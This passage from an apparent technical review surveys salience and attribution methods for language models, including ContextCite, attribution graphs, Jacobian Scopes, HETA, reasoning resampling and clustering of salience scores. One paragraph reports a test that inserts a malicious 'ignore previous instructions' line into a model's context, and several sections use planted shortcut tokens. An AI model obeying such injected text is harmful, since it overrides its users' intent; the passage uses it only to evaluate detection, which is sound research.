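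Caraker and colleagues' evidence on language models is a small experiment with DistilBERT. They made ten variants of the model by adding random noise to its attention parameters, and scored each token in ten sentences by the average attention it received. Of 59 pairs of adjacent tokens, 88 per cent were unstable, meaning that their order changed in more than 10 per cent of cases. "Extremely" and "poor" swapped places half the time. But adding noise is a crude substitute for retraining, and they estimate that it moved the parameters much further than fine-tuning does. When they fine-tuned the model on film reviews from five random seeds, only 14.5 per cent of pairs were unstable, and the average rank correlation between variants was 0.96, compared with 0.64 for the noisy variants. Training for three epochs instead of one did not change the share of unstable pairs.

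Caraker and colleagues call this suggestive evidence and say that their theorem doesn't formally cover attention in transformers such as DistilBERT. Attention weights aren't Shapley values, and groups of correlated columns in a table have no clear counterpart among positions in a sentence. The experiment also ranks tokens by attention, which is a poor guide to importance in such models, so it doesn't show how often retraining would reorder the tokens under IG or Grad-L2.

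## Do the tests still work for models that generate text?

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on classifiers, which produce one output for a whole text. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, chooses one, and adds it to the text it reads at the next step. Each step is a classification over the vocabulary, so any salience method for classifiers can explain it, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. But an answer of 200 tokens has 200 steps, and the early ones influence the later ones.

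### Choosing an output to explain

The simplest choice is to explain the logit of one next token. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo", and removing either "capital" or "Japan" lowers the logit of "Tokyo" by 3. Leave-one-out then gives both words a score of 3. The scores can change if we instead explain the difference between the logits of "Tokyo" and "Paris". If removing "capital" also lowers the logit of "Paris" by 3, but removing "Japan" doesn't affect it, then "capital" scores 0 and "Japan" scores 3. Contrasting "Tokyo" with "Osaka" might reverse these scores, because "Japan" raises the logits of both cities and "capital" raises only that of "Tokyo".

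In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) criticise the contrastive method TDD because its scores depend heavily on which alternative the user picks. But users should want some dependence, because "Why Tokyo and not Paris?" and "Why Tokyo and not Osaka?" are different questions.

Explaining a token's log-probability also involves a contrast. With zⱼ for the logit of token j and pⱼ for its probability,

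log pₜ = zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

∇ log pₜ = ∇zₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

The last term is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The log-probability therefore depends on how the token's logit compares with those of the other tokens the model could have written. Unlike in the two-class classifier, switching from logit to probability can change how a single-gradient method ranks the input tokens.

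For a whole response R with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the log-probability is a sum over the steps:

log p(R | prompt) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Leave-one-out and GxI scores for the separate steps add up in the same way. The sum weights every token in the response equally, so someone who cares about one figure in a long answer may get scores that mostly explain the wording around it.

If we explain only the final figure and hold the earlier generated text fixed, we also miss the prompt's influence through that text. Suppose the prompt says that Anna has 3 apples and buys 2 more, and the model writes "3 + 2 = 5. The answer is 5." To explain the last "5", we delete the 2 from the prompt but keep the response up to that point. The model can still copy "5" from its equation, so the 2 gets a score near zero. But without the 2 in the prompt, the model probably wouldn't have written that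 equation.

### Removing sentences from the context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) identifies the parts of the context, such as retrieved articles, that led a model to write its response. The paper distinguishes this from finding passages that support the response. If a model misreads an article, a passage caused its statement even though none supports it. If the model answers from what it learned in training, no passage should get a high score.

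ContextCite usually scores whole sentences. It draws random lists v of ones and zeros that say which sentences stay, deletes the rest, and computes the probability f(v) of the original response. It then finds the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σ [log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the sampled lists. This is much like LIME with equal weight for every mask, plus a penalty λ that pushes most of the scores to zero. The penalty helps because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences of context, 32 random deletions were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98.

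Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They used Llama with 8 billion parameters and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Their first metric is the drop in the response's log-probability when the 1, 3 or 5 top-scored sentences are removed, which is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. Their second, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well the scores predict the effect of random deletions. The prediction for each shortened context is the sum of its sentences' scores. If three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the prediction is 4 for a context with the first two and 1 for a context with the last two. The metric is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

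With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient size, semantic similarity and leave-one-out in every setting. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi-3-mini. The second metric favours ContextCite because it measures how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions, and ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions. This isn't a problem if the user wants to know what happens when a passage is removed. Removing a sentence from a context also leaves more ordinary text than removing a word from a sentence.

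In a third experiment, which didn't use deletion as its standard, Cohen-Wang and colleagues added a malicious instruction to the context, such as one to ignore previous instructions. ContextCite gave it the highest score of any source more than 95 per cent of the time. Such an instruction works rather like a planted shortcut, but it is an easy case because one passage overrides everything else.

When the user selects one statement from a longer response, ContextCite computes the probability of that statement given the response text before it, which stays fixed. It would therefore give the 2 in the apple problem a low score for the final "5".

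### Sending relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit of the token to be explained, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle as conservation, meaning that the contributions in each layer add up to the logit. Suppose a unit's value of 6 is the sum of 2 from one input and 4 from another. If the unit has a relevance of 3, a proportional rule passes 1 to the first input and 2 to the second.

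Attention layers are harder for LRP because they multiply weights by content, and both depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to these layers. Earlier versions for transformers left out the blocks between the attention layers. *AttnLRP* reports that the method takes about as much computation as one backward pass, which makes it practical for large models.

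Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and image models, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. Conservation alone would be weak evidence of faithfulness because, like completeness, it fixes only the total of the scores and not how that total is divided among the tokens. AttnLRP explains one output at a time, so it doesn't by itself trace the prompt's influence through earlier parts of an answer.

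### Following influence through the generated text

Walker and Ewetz propose an attribution graph for this purpose. They take any ordinary salience method and score every earlier token, or in practice every earlier sentence, for its influence on each generated one. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum. If A(t, i) is the resulting share of item i in generated item t, the total influence of prompt item j on t is

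C(t, j) = A(t, j) + Σᵢ A(t, i) · C(i, j)

where the sum runs over the text generated before t.

Suppose the prompt has two sentences, and the model writes an equation and then an answer. The first sentence has a share of 0.6 in the equation, and the second has 0.4. In the answer, the equation has a share of 0.9, the first sentence 0.1 and the second 0. The first sentence's total share in the answer is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.64, and the second's is 0 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36. The simpler practice, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, keeps only the direct scores of 0.1 and 0, so it misses the second sentence.

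The graph makes some strong assumptions. The prompt's shares always add up to 1, even if the model answered from its training and the raw scores were tiny. Raw scores of 0.003 and 0.001 become 0.75 and 0.25, just as 3 and 1 would. Unlike ContextCite, the graph therefore can't show that no sentence mattered. It also assumes that a generated sentence passes on influence from its sources in proportion to how much each one influenced it. If a generated sentence contains a name from one passage and a number from another, and the answer uses only the number, the passage with the name still gets credit.

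Walker and Ewetz compared graphs with row attribution for five underlying methods, including IG and sentence replacement. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of material:

- **Facts.** The prompt lists nine claims and asks for three of them. The method has to explain two of the three the model lists.
- **MorehopQA.** Long questions require several steps of reasoning over a passage.
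- **Math.** Arithmetic word problems have the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.

The deletion tests replace prompt sentences one by one with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measure the area under the curve of the output's probability. On MorehopQA and Facts with the two larger models, the graph did better in all 40 comparisons, with an area 11 per cent smaller on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on Math, where the area was 16 per cent smaller on average.

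The 40 successes are not independent, because the two metrics are closely related and the tests reuse the same texts. Some are also tiny, such as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184. But each comparison changes only the graph, not the underlying method, model or test, which makes it fairer than most comparisons between salience methods. The result is good evidence that indirect influence matters in these tasks.

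The choice of underlying method often mattered more than adding the graph. On MorehopQA with the larger Llama, adding the graph to IG reduced the area from 0.474 to 0.412. A method that replaces sentences and measures how the next-token probabilities change got 0.332 without a graph. That method makes the same replacement as the test, which gives it the advantage Ju and colleagues described.

For Math, Walker and Ewetz also measured attribution coverage, the share of real sentences whose score lies between half and one and a half times an equal share. With four real sentences, each should get between 0.125 and 0.375 of the total. The graph won 17 of 20 comparisons, but the best coverage was only 0.64. The metric assumes the model relies on every real sentence about equally. If the model ignored one, a faithful method would score badly, so coverage partly tests plausibility.

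### Explaining the whole distribution

*Jacobian Scopes*, by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), returns to a single step but broadens what can be explained about it. Let y be the model's last hidden state, which a matrix W turns into logits, and let Jᵢ be the matrix of slopes of y with respect to token i's embedding. Each score has the form

scoreᵢ = ‖vᵀJᵢ‖₂

where v is the direction in which changes to y interest the user. There are three versions.

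- **Semantic Scope** sets v to the row of W for one target token. This is Grad-L2 applied to that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** sets v to the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole next-token distribution most. It finds this direction as the leading eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p lists the probabilities.
- **Temperature Scope** sets v to the direction of y itself. Making y longer multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident without changing its first choice. Two logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and doubling the logits gives 0.88 and 0.12.

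Fisher Scope suits cases where many continuations are acceptable. When Llama translated a difficult line of Dante, it spread its probability over several phrasings, so an explanation of any one word would have depended on an arbitrary choice of phrasing.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context, and on German–English translations. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and IG did better on translation with the largest Gemma model.

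Liu and colleagues compared the best of three Scopes with the best of two gradient methods, picking each after seeing the results, which gave the Scopes more chances to score well. Most of the margins are small. For the smallest Llama on LAMBADA, the average drops were 0.26 for random scores, 1.19 for IG, 1.28 for GxI, and 1.32 for both Fisher and Temperature Scope. All the gradient methods clearly beat random scores, but the test gives much weaker evidence about which of them to prefer.

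Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, since neither uses the target token and the metric measures only that token's probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. Another possible explanation is that zeroing those tokens disrupts the model generally, which also lowers the target's probability. Measuring the drop in the target's logit relative to a plausible alternative's would help distinguish the two explanations.

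### HETA

Pramanik and colleagues combine three quantities:

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ · (0.5 · Sᵢ + 0.5 · Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention flow that reaches the position being predicted, adjusted for the size of the content it carries. Sᵢ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. Iᵢ is the change in the next-token distribution when the token is masked. HETA includes curvature to detect influence where the gradient is zero, but this doesn't work in every case of saturation. In the toy model with two insults, the curvature is also zero and masking one insult changes nothing, so HETA would score both insults at zero.

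HETA was tested on three existing datasets, with models from GPT-J (6 billion parameters) to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The metrics were versions of soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. HETA scored best in every comparison, often by a wide margin. On a task with distracting sentences between related words, HETA's soft comprehensiveness for GPT-J was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next-best method and 1.42 for ContextCite.

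Huang and Chan showed that the original soft metrics can reward a method for the size of its scores as well as their order. Pramanik and colleagues describe no correction for this, and their main results include no random scores for comparison. The gap may therefore be partly due to how each method scales its scores. They also write in their discussion that ReAGent consistently came second, but in the GPT-J results it was behind IG on two of the three datasets.

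The HETA paper also includes a more controlled test, using 2,000 texts that each join a piece of a story to a science passage and a question about the passage. Its Dependent Sentence Attribution score is the salience of selected tokens in the science passage minus that of selected tokens in the story, after all the scores are scaled to sum to 1. Because HETA's salience scores can't be negative, this difference can't exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. Whatever the reason, readers can't interpret those values using the paper's definition.

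GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled the supporting words, although the results call these words "human-annotated tokens". A model may also know where photosynthesis takes place without reading the passage. Low scores for the passage would then be faithful, but the test would penalise them.

### Comparing the claims

| Source | Output explained | Test material | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | A sentence of the response | Questions on documents, news summaries | Log-probability drop without top sentences, prediction of random deletions |
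| Walker and Ewetz | Chosen sentences of the response | Lists of facts, arithmetic, multi-step questions | Area under a deletion curve, coverage of relevant sentences |
| Liu and colleagues | One logit, the next-token distribution, or confidence | Last words of passages, translation | Log-probability drop with top tokens zeroed |
| Pramanik and colleagues | One next token | Distracting sentences, stories, biographies, mixed passages | Soft metrics, salience on the relevant passage |

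No two of these papers share a dataset or a main metric, so their claims to be best can't be compared. An area that is 11 per cent smaller can't be converted into a larger drop in log-probability or a soft score of 10.3. Walker and Ewetz left ContextCite out of their comparison because they think methods of its kind have different strengths and limits. ContextCite came first in the tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who introduced it, but did poorly in those by Pramanik and colleagues. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the user choose the unit and also tried single words, although Pramanik and colleagues describe the method as limited to sentences.

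Deletion tests still run on generated text, but their results depend on more choices. The researcher still has to decide what replaces the deleted text, but also which part of the response to measure and whether to keep the text that leads up to it. A common benchmark would need to fix those choices and score all the methods on the same units. It would still have to deal with the disagreements that Huang and Chan found after correcting the soft metrics.

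### Sampling new reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering. This makes the problem of fixed text more serious, because the reasoning may contain the answer several times. It also suggests a different test, in which researchers stop the model partway through its reasoning and let it generate the rest again.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do this before and after each step of the reasoning, where a step is a block of text between blank lines. They sample 50 continuations from each point and count how many end in the same answer as the original. The importance of a step is the difference:

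advantage = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model checks its work twice. It first writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, which doesn't change the probability of its final answer. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. This check uncovers a wrong sign and raises the probability from about 52 to about 94 per cent. A reader who saw only the two sentences would have little reason to rank one above the other.

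Most differences are harder to measure. With 50 samples on each side, a single comparison reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more, and detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 samples per side. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the probability stays level between occasional jumps, and pool the samples from neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if it is at least 95 per cent likely to have caused a jump of more than 10 points and the jump can be located at exactly that step. In simulations, this method found about half of the 15-point jumps and 96 per cent of the 30-point jumps. When the probability climbs gradually, the method tends to wrongly attribute the whole climb to one step.

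Du and colleagues then asked whether language models could identify the consequential steps by reading the reasoning. Fewer than 2 per cent of the steps in the main test set were consequential. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.02 for random guessing. Even perfect judgement wouldn't score 1, because the labels come from samples. They therefore estimated the highest achievable score by using half of the samples to predict labels based on the other half.

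The best off-the-shelf judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped, but mostly for reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on that reasoning, against a ceiling of about 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on reasoning that ended in a correct answer, against a ceiling of at least 0.51. Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

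The labels cover only mathematics problems and small Qwen models, so judges might do better on other problems or models. Still, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility. People and models that can easily read a chain of reasoning may be unable to tell which parts of it mattered.

### What resampling measures

Deletion tests whether the model can do without a step it has already written, while resampling tests whether writing the step changed the likely outcome. Resampling also avoids broken inputs, because the model continues from its own text, and it captures any effect the step has through later reasoning.

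The two can give opposite results. Du and colleagues consider a model working out a logical expression that it can always solve. One step computes part of the expression, and the answer depends on it. From any earlier point, the model would have gone on to compute that part and reach the right answer, so its chance of success is 100 per cent both before and after the step, and the step's advantage is zero. But deleting the step's result and forcing an immediate answer might well cause an error.

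Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had earlier resampled reasoning sentence by sentence, with 100 continuations each. They compare the whole distribution of final answers with the KL divergence, which for distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before a sentence and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after it. The divergence is 0.42, but if the first answer is the model's final one, the sentence's advantage is zero because that answer's probability hasn't changed. The divergence also has no sign, so it can't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its final answer or away from it. Du and colleagues prefer advantage for both reasons, but divergence may be more useful for finding where the model was choosing between several answers.

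Bogdan and colleagues also have a counterfactual version, which uses only the samples where the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. This comes closer to estimating what would have happened without the sentence. Du and colleagues object that when a model nearly always writes the same thing, few samples are different enough to use, so the estimate becomes very noisy. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that organise the reasoning mattered more than individual calculations, and a second model showed similar patterns on 20 solutions. Du and colleagues found that calculation was among the kinds of step most often consequential in correct responses when the model they tested had its reasoning mode on. The models, measures and units differ, so it is hard to tell whether these findings really conflict.

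Resampling may still underestimate a sentence's importance if the model repeats its content later. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often restate an idea after it is removed, and counts how many interventions it takes to keep the idea out. Its stricter measure compares the original answers with answers from reasoning in which the idea never appears.

All this requires far more computation than a gradient. At 50 continuations per step, the model has to write about 5,000 complete continuations for reasoning with 100 steps and 30,000 for reasoning with 600. Du and colleagues left out anything longer than 600 steps for their reasoning model. Leave-one-out takes 101 runs for 100 steps and generates no new text.

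Resampling also scores steps, not single tokens. It shows that the second self-check mattered, but not whether "coordinate" or "A" did. It doesn't score the prompt either, because the model didn't write the prompt and there are no alternatives to sample. When Du and colleagues added a hint to questions about who was in the wrong in an everyday conflict, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent, apparently because the hint often settled the answer before the reasoning began. To find out which words in a prompt have this effect, a developer would have to change them and sample complete new answers.

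## How far can an analysis built on salience scores be trusted?

Salience scores explain one output at a time, but a developer usually wants to know what a model does across thousands of texts. Reading highlights one by one is slow, and a few examples can mislead. If a classifier labels two sentences as contradictory and "not" gets the highest score, the classifier may link "not" with contradiction whatever the sentences say, or "not" may be what makes these two sentences contradict each other. Several groups have therefore pooled scores from many texts and looked for patterns, but any errors in the scores also enter this second analysis.

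Ebert and colleagues group texts by their most salient tokens, which they say requires a salience method that "reliably identifies important tokens". They chose Grad-L2 because it had been very good at finding planted shortcuts in BERT, and they repeated two experiments with IG. The comparison shows what can happen when a method doesn't meet this requirement.

### Turning scores into clusters

Texts differ in length, so Ebert and colleagues convert each one into a list with a number for every token in BERT's vocabulary. The number is the token's salience score, or zero if the token isn't in the text. If a token occurs several times, they keep the score with the largest absolute value. They then set all but the five largest numbers to zero and rescale the list so that the squares of its numbers sum to 1.

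For two such lists r and s, the squared distance is

‖r − s‖² = 2 − 2 Σⱼ rⱼsⱼ

so two texts are close if they have high scores on the same tokens. Suppose one review has 0.6 for "3" and 0.8 for "10", and another has 0.6 for "4" and 0.8 for "10". Their squared distance is 2 − 2 · 0.64 = 0.72. If the salience method had instead given the second review 0.6 for "plot" and 0.8 for "dull", the squared distance would be 2, although both reviews contain a mark out of ten. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the texts into a chosen number of clusters so that texts in the same cluster are close together. The developer reads off the tokens with the highest average score in each cluster.

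For comparison, Ebert and colleagues also clustered the texts in three ways that don't use salience scores. One weights each token by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the predicted class:

PMI = log [p(token, class) / (p(token) · p(class))]

If half of all reviews are negative and 80 per cent of those with "boring" are, the PMI of "boring" with the negative class is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A token that is equally common in both classes has a PMI of zero. The other two use the average of the text's token embeddings and the summary of the whole text that BERT computes in its last layer.

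### Good on planted tokens, poor on real ratings

The first test used short film reviews with planted shortcuts, in which a pair of invented tokens determines the label. The model put 227 test reviews containing such a pair in one class. Ebert and colleagues grouped the reviews in that class into three clusters and checked whether those 227 fell into the same one. Precision is the share of a cluster's texts that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of all texts with the pattern that are in the cluster.

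The second test used real data. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 IMDb reviews that a BERT classifier had judged negative and grouped them into five clusters. Using search patterns, they found that 245 of the reviews contained a numeric rating, such as "3 out of 10". These are the results for the cluster with the highest precision, with precision first and recall second.

| Clusters based on | Planted tokens | Numeric ratings |
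|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.50 |
| IG | 1.00, 0.85 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| PMI | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.12, 0.19 |
| Average embedding | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.16, 0.13 |
| BERT's summary of the text | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.12, 0.58 |

With Grad-L2, the top tokens of one IMDb cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", while those of the other four were mostly words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". A developer who had never thought about ratings would have noticed that the first cluster was different. The result hardly changed when Ebert and colleagues made 20 clusters or kept all the scores instead of the top five.

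IG's best cluster held 12 per cent of the reviews and 16 per cent of the ratings, only slightly better than a random selection. PMI did about as badly because a token like "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews. Ebert and colleagues don't state which baseline input they used for IG, and the planted-shortcut experiments showed that this choice matters a great deal on BERT. The comparison is therefore evidence against IG as they ran it, and another baseline might do better.

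This failure was hard to predict from the first test, where IG's cluster contained 85 per cent of the planted pairs and nothing else. That test was probably easier partly because the planted tokens are identical in every text, whereas ratings take many forms and share fewer tokens. Clustering is also lenient, because it may work even if only one token of the pair is among the top five. Bastings and colleagues required both tokens to be in the top two, and IG's precision on BERT was at most 0.58 for a similar cue in the same kind of reviews. Even without salience scores, BERT's summaries gave perfect clusters in the first test, but they then failed on the ratings. Passing such an easy test is weak evidence that an analysis will work on real data.

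### The missing half of the ratings

Even with Grad-L2, about 123 of the reviews with a rating ended up in other clusters. Ebert and colleagues found that most of these had at most one digit among their five highest-scored tokens. The reviews therefore ended up there because their ratings had received low scores, not because the clustering failed. Either Grad-L2 missed tokens that the model relied on, or the model relied on something else in those reviews. They comment that patterns in real data are subtler than planted ones and don't fully determine the label, which fits the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first.

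Some of the 123 may not be misses. The search patterns also match phrases such as "the two stars", which in a film review can refer to the actors. The model read at most 500 tokens of each review, so it couldn't have used a rating at the end of a longer review.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) offer indirect evidence about the rest in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 IMDb reviews and altered the ratings that appeared in 100 test reviews.

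| Change to the rating | Predicted class changed | Probability of the original class fell |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9% | 83% |
| Replaced by 10 minus the rating | 34% | 85% |
| Replaced by the opposite extreme | 38% | 89% |

The rating seems to have had some effect in most reviews, but in 91 per cent of them the model reached the same verdict without it. If Ebert and colleagues' model behaved similarly, the rating probably influenced its output on more than half of the 245 reviews, and Grad-L2 missed some of those cases. But a rating that barely changes the output deserves a low score, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues report only how often the probability fell, not by how much, and don't compare this with the effect of removing other tokens.

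Redundancy makes it harder to say whether a model used a token. In a scathing review that ends in "1/10", both the text and the rating support a negative verdict. The toy comment with two insults is similar, and Grad-L2 gives both insults a score of zero. Whether the model "used" the rating depends on whether "used" means that the rating was necessary for the verdict or that it would have been sufficient on its own.

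Comparing the effect of masking the rating in the two groups of reviews would narrow this down. If masking lowered the probability of "negative" by an average of 0.20 in the reviews that Grad-L2 clustered together and by 0.01 in those it scattered, the scores would have separated the two groups correctly. If the drop were 0.20 in both, Grad-L2 would have missed half of the cases. Swapping in a contrary rating as well would help with the redundant reviews. Ebert and colleagues report neither experiment.

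Their recall of 0.50 therefore means that the analysis found half of the reviews *containing* a rating. It may have found a different share of the reviews in which the model *relied* on one. If the model relied on the rating in only 150 of the 245 reviews, and the analysis found 122 of those, its recall would be 81 per cent. IG would still do poorly under the same assumption. Its cluster contained about 39 reviews with a rating, which would be 26 per cent of 150, and 87 per cent of the cluster would still be other reviews.

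### How errors pass into the analysis

It seems natural to say that an analysis is only as good as its salience method, but this is too simple. Suppose a model relies on a cue in N texts, and the method puts the cue among the top tokens with probability q, independently in each text. The expected number of texts in which the cue shows up is

qN, with a standard deviation of √(Nq(1 − q))

For N = 245 and q = 0.5, that is about 122 texts, give or take 8. A reader of the pooled results would notice a token that comes up 122 times, so a method that misses half of the cases can still reveal the pattern. Even with q = 0.1, the method would find the cue in about 25 texts. If q is zero, it would never find the cue, however large the dataset.

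In practice q probably varies from cue to cue, and pooling doesn't correct for this. If a model relies on each of two cues in 200 texts, and the method's q is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the analysis shows the first in 180 texts and the second in 20. A developer would conclude that the first problem is nine times as common. Analyzing more texts would make this ratio more precise but wouldn't correct it.

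A consistent error can also make a model appear to follow a different rule from the one it uses. On the LSTM, Grad-L2 seems to have ranked one token of a planted pair at the top and the other much further down. Someone analyzing thousands of such rankings would mistake a two-token rule for a one-token rule, and the result would look convincing because it was so regular.

For the same reason, pooling does not remove false alarms. In Clark and colleagues' experiments with images, several methods highlighted a visible watermark whether or not the model had learned to use it. If a salience method did the same with a conspicuous token, the texts containing that token could form a neat cluster even though the model ignores it. The size of the cluster would then show only how common the token is.

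An analysis can also lose information that the scores contained. Ebert and colleagues' lists ignore word order, text length and token position, so they can't show patterns that depend on them. For the ordered pair "zeroa" and "onea", even perfect scores would produce clusters that reveal the two tokens but not the rule that connects them.

### Useful findings from a weak method

The other experiments by Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that pooling can also produce a good analysis from poor scores. They added "dragon" to positive film reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, in 30 per cent of the training data, and checked how often the planted word got the top score. The gradient ranked it first in 12.1 per cent of cases and IG in 13.5 per cent. Bastings and colleagues attributed these low figures to averaging each token's gradient.

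That is probably not the whole explanation. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient themselves, on a single planted token in the same dataset, they still found it 41 per cent of the time. Another difference is that Pezeshkpour and colleagues' planted word, "dragon", always agreed with the real sentiment of the review. Their classifier could get the label from either, and they report no check that it relied on "dragon", so some of the low scores may have been faithful.

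Their own proposal, training-feature attribution, looks for patterns in the training data. For a given prediction, it ranks the training texts either by their estimated influence on it or by how similarly BERT represents them. It then scores each token in the top and bottom 10 per cent of texts by its effect on that influence or similarity. Finally, it takes the highest-scoring token from each text and counts which tokens come up most often.

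| Method | Planted word ranked first | Number from 1 to 10 in the top five, IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | 12.1% | 64% |
| IG | 13.5% | 78% |
| Similar training texts, gradient | 48.7% | 84% |
| Influential training texts, gradient | 50.6% | 98% |
| Similar training texts, word-count classifier | 99.0% | 99% |

The success rate on planted words rose from 12 to about 50 per cent with the same flawed averaging. Pooling many texts probably accounts for part of the gain, although the gradient here is also taken of a different quantity. The method in the last row uses no salience scores. It fits a simple linear classifier on word counts to tell the most similar training texts from the least similar ones, then picks the words with the largest weights. Its success suggests that BERT's representation of a review responded strongly to the planted word. This makes it less likely that the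 BERT classifier ignored the word, though a model can represent something without using it.

In 78 of 100 IMDb reviews that contained a rating, IG put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens, whereas the IG clusters of Ebert and colleagues hardly picked up ratings. These results are compatible, because the first test counted any such number as a success, whether or not it was the rating. A cluster forms only if the ratings in many reviews get large scores relative to the other tokens. The models also differed, and the IG settings may have too. So salience scores that are good enough for one purpose may be too poor for another.

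### When errors are cheap

The harm from an error in a salience score depends on how the analyst uses the score. In metamorphic testing, a developer changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines whether salience scores can help to choose the changes. In this use, a falsely high score leads to little more than a wasted test, because the developer can see from the output whether the model failed. A falsely low score is more harmful, since a failure may go unnoticed if nobody changes the word that triggers it.

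Errors may also be smaller if the scores explain a simple model. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, studied where BERT stores information about a sentence. They averaged the token representations in one layer, trained a small classifier to predict a property of the sentence from the average, and computed a score like GxI for each token's representation. These scores only have to explain the small classifier, not the whole of BERT. If that classifier is linear, the scores are exact, up to a common factor.

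One of Mohebbi and colleagues' tasks was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They had made the swaps themselves, so they knew which words to check. The swapped words got much higher salience scores than the same words in the original sentence. Without using salience scores, they also measured how far each token's representation moved after the swap. From layer to layer, the movement of the swapped tokens closely followed the classifier's accuracy, which supports the conclusion that BERT encodes the disturbance in those tokens.

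In other uses an error is easy to notice but also easy to misread. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, kept only the tokens with the most attention and trained a new classifier on them. On short film reviews cut to 20 per cent of their tokens, its F1 was 0.83, against 0.91 for a classifier that read everything. They then changed how they trained the first model by adding a penalty to its usual training loss:

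loss = classification loss + λ · KL(attention, word salience)

The "word salience" here comes from TextRank, which ranks the words of a text by their links to neighbouring words. TextRank uses neither the model nor the labels, so it isn't a salience method in the sense used so far. With the penalty, F1 rose to 0.87 on the shortened reviews and from 0.48 to 0.53 on another of the five datasets. There was no significant gain on the other three.

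A bad selection of tokens shows up here as lost accuracy, so this use is fairly safe for someone who only wants a classifier that reads short extracts. But as with ROAR, the result for a newly trained classifier doesn't show what the first model relied on. Chrysostomou and Aletras offer separate evidence of faithfulness: in 19 of 20 comparisons, training with the penalty significantly reduced the number of top-scored tokens they had to delete to change the model's prediction. This evidence has the usual weaknesses of a deletion test, and it comes from a model whose training pushed its attention towards TextRank's choices.

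### Checks by insertion and masking

Once a developer has used salience scores to pick out some tokens, they can test those tokens on the model without relying on the scores again. Ebert and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. They averaged the scores over all the toxic training comments and kept the ten tokens with the highest averages. They then inserted each token at a random place in 10,000 non-toxic test comments and recorded the change in the probability of "toxic". In a second experiment, they replaced every occurrence of the tokens in toxic test comments with the mask token. They ran the same tests on the ten tokens with the highest PMI and on a published list of 13 identity terms, such as "gay" and "muslim".

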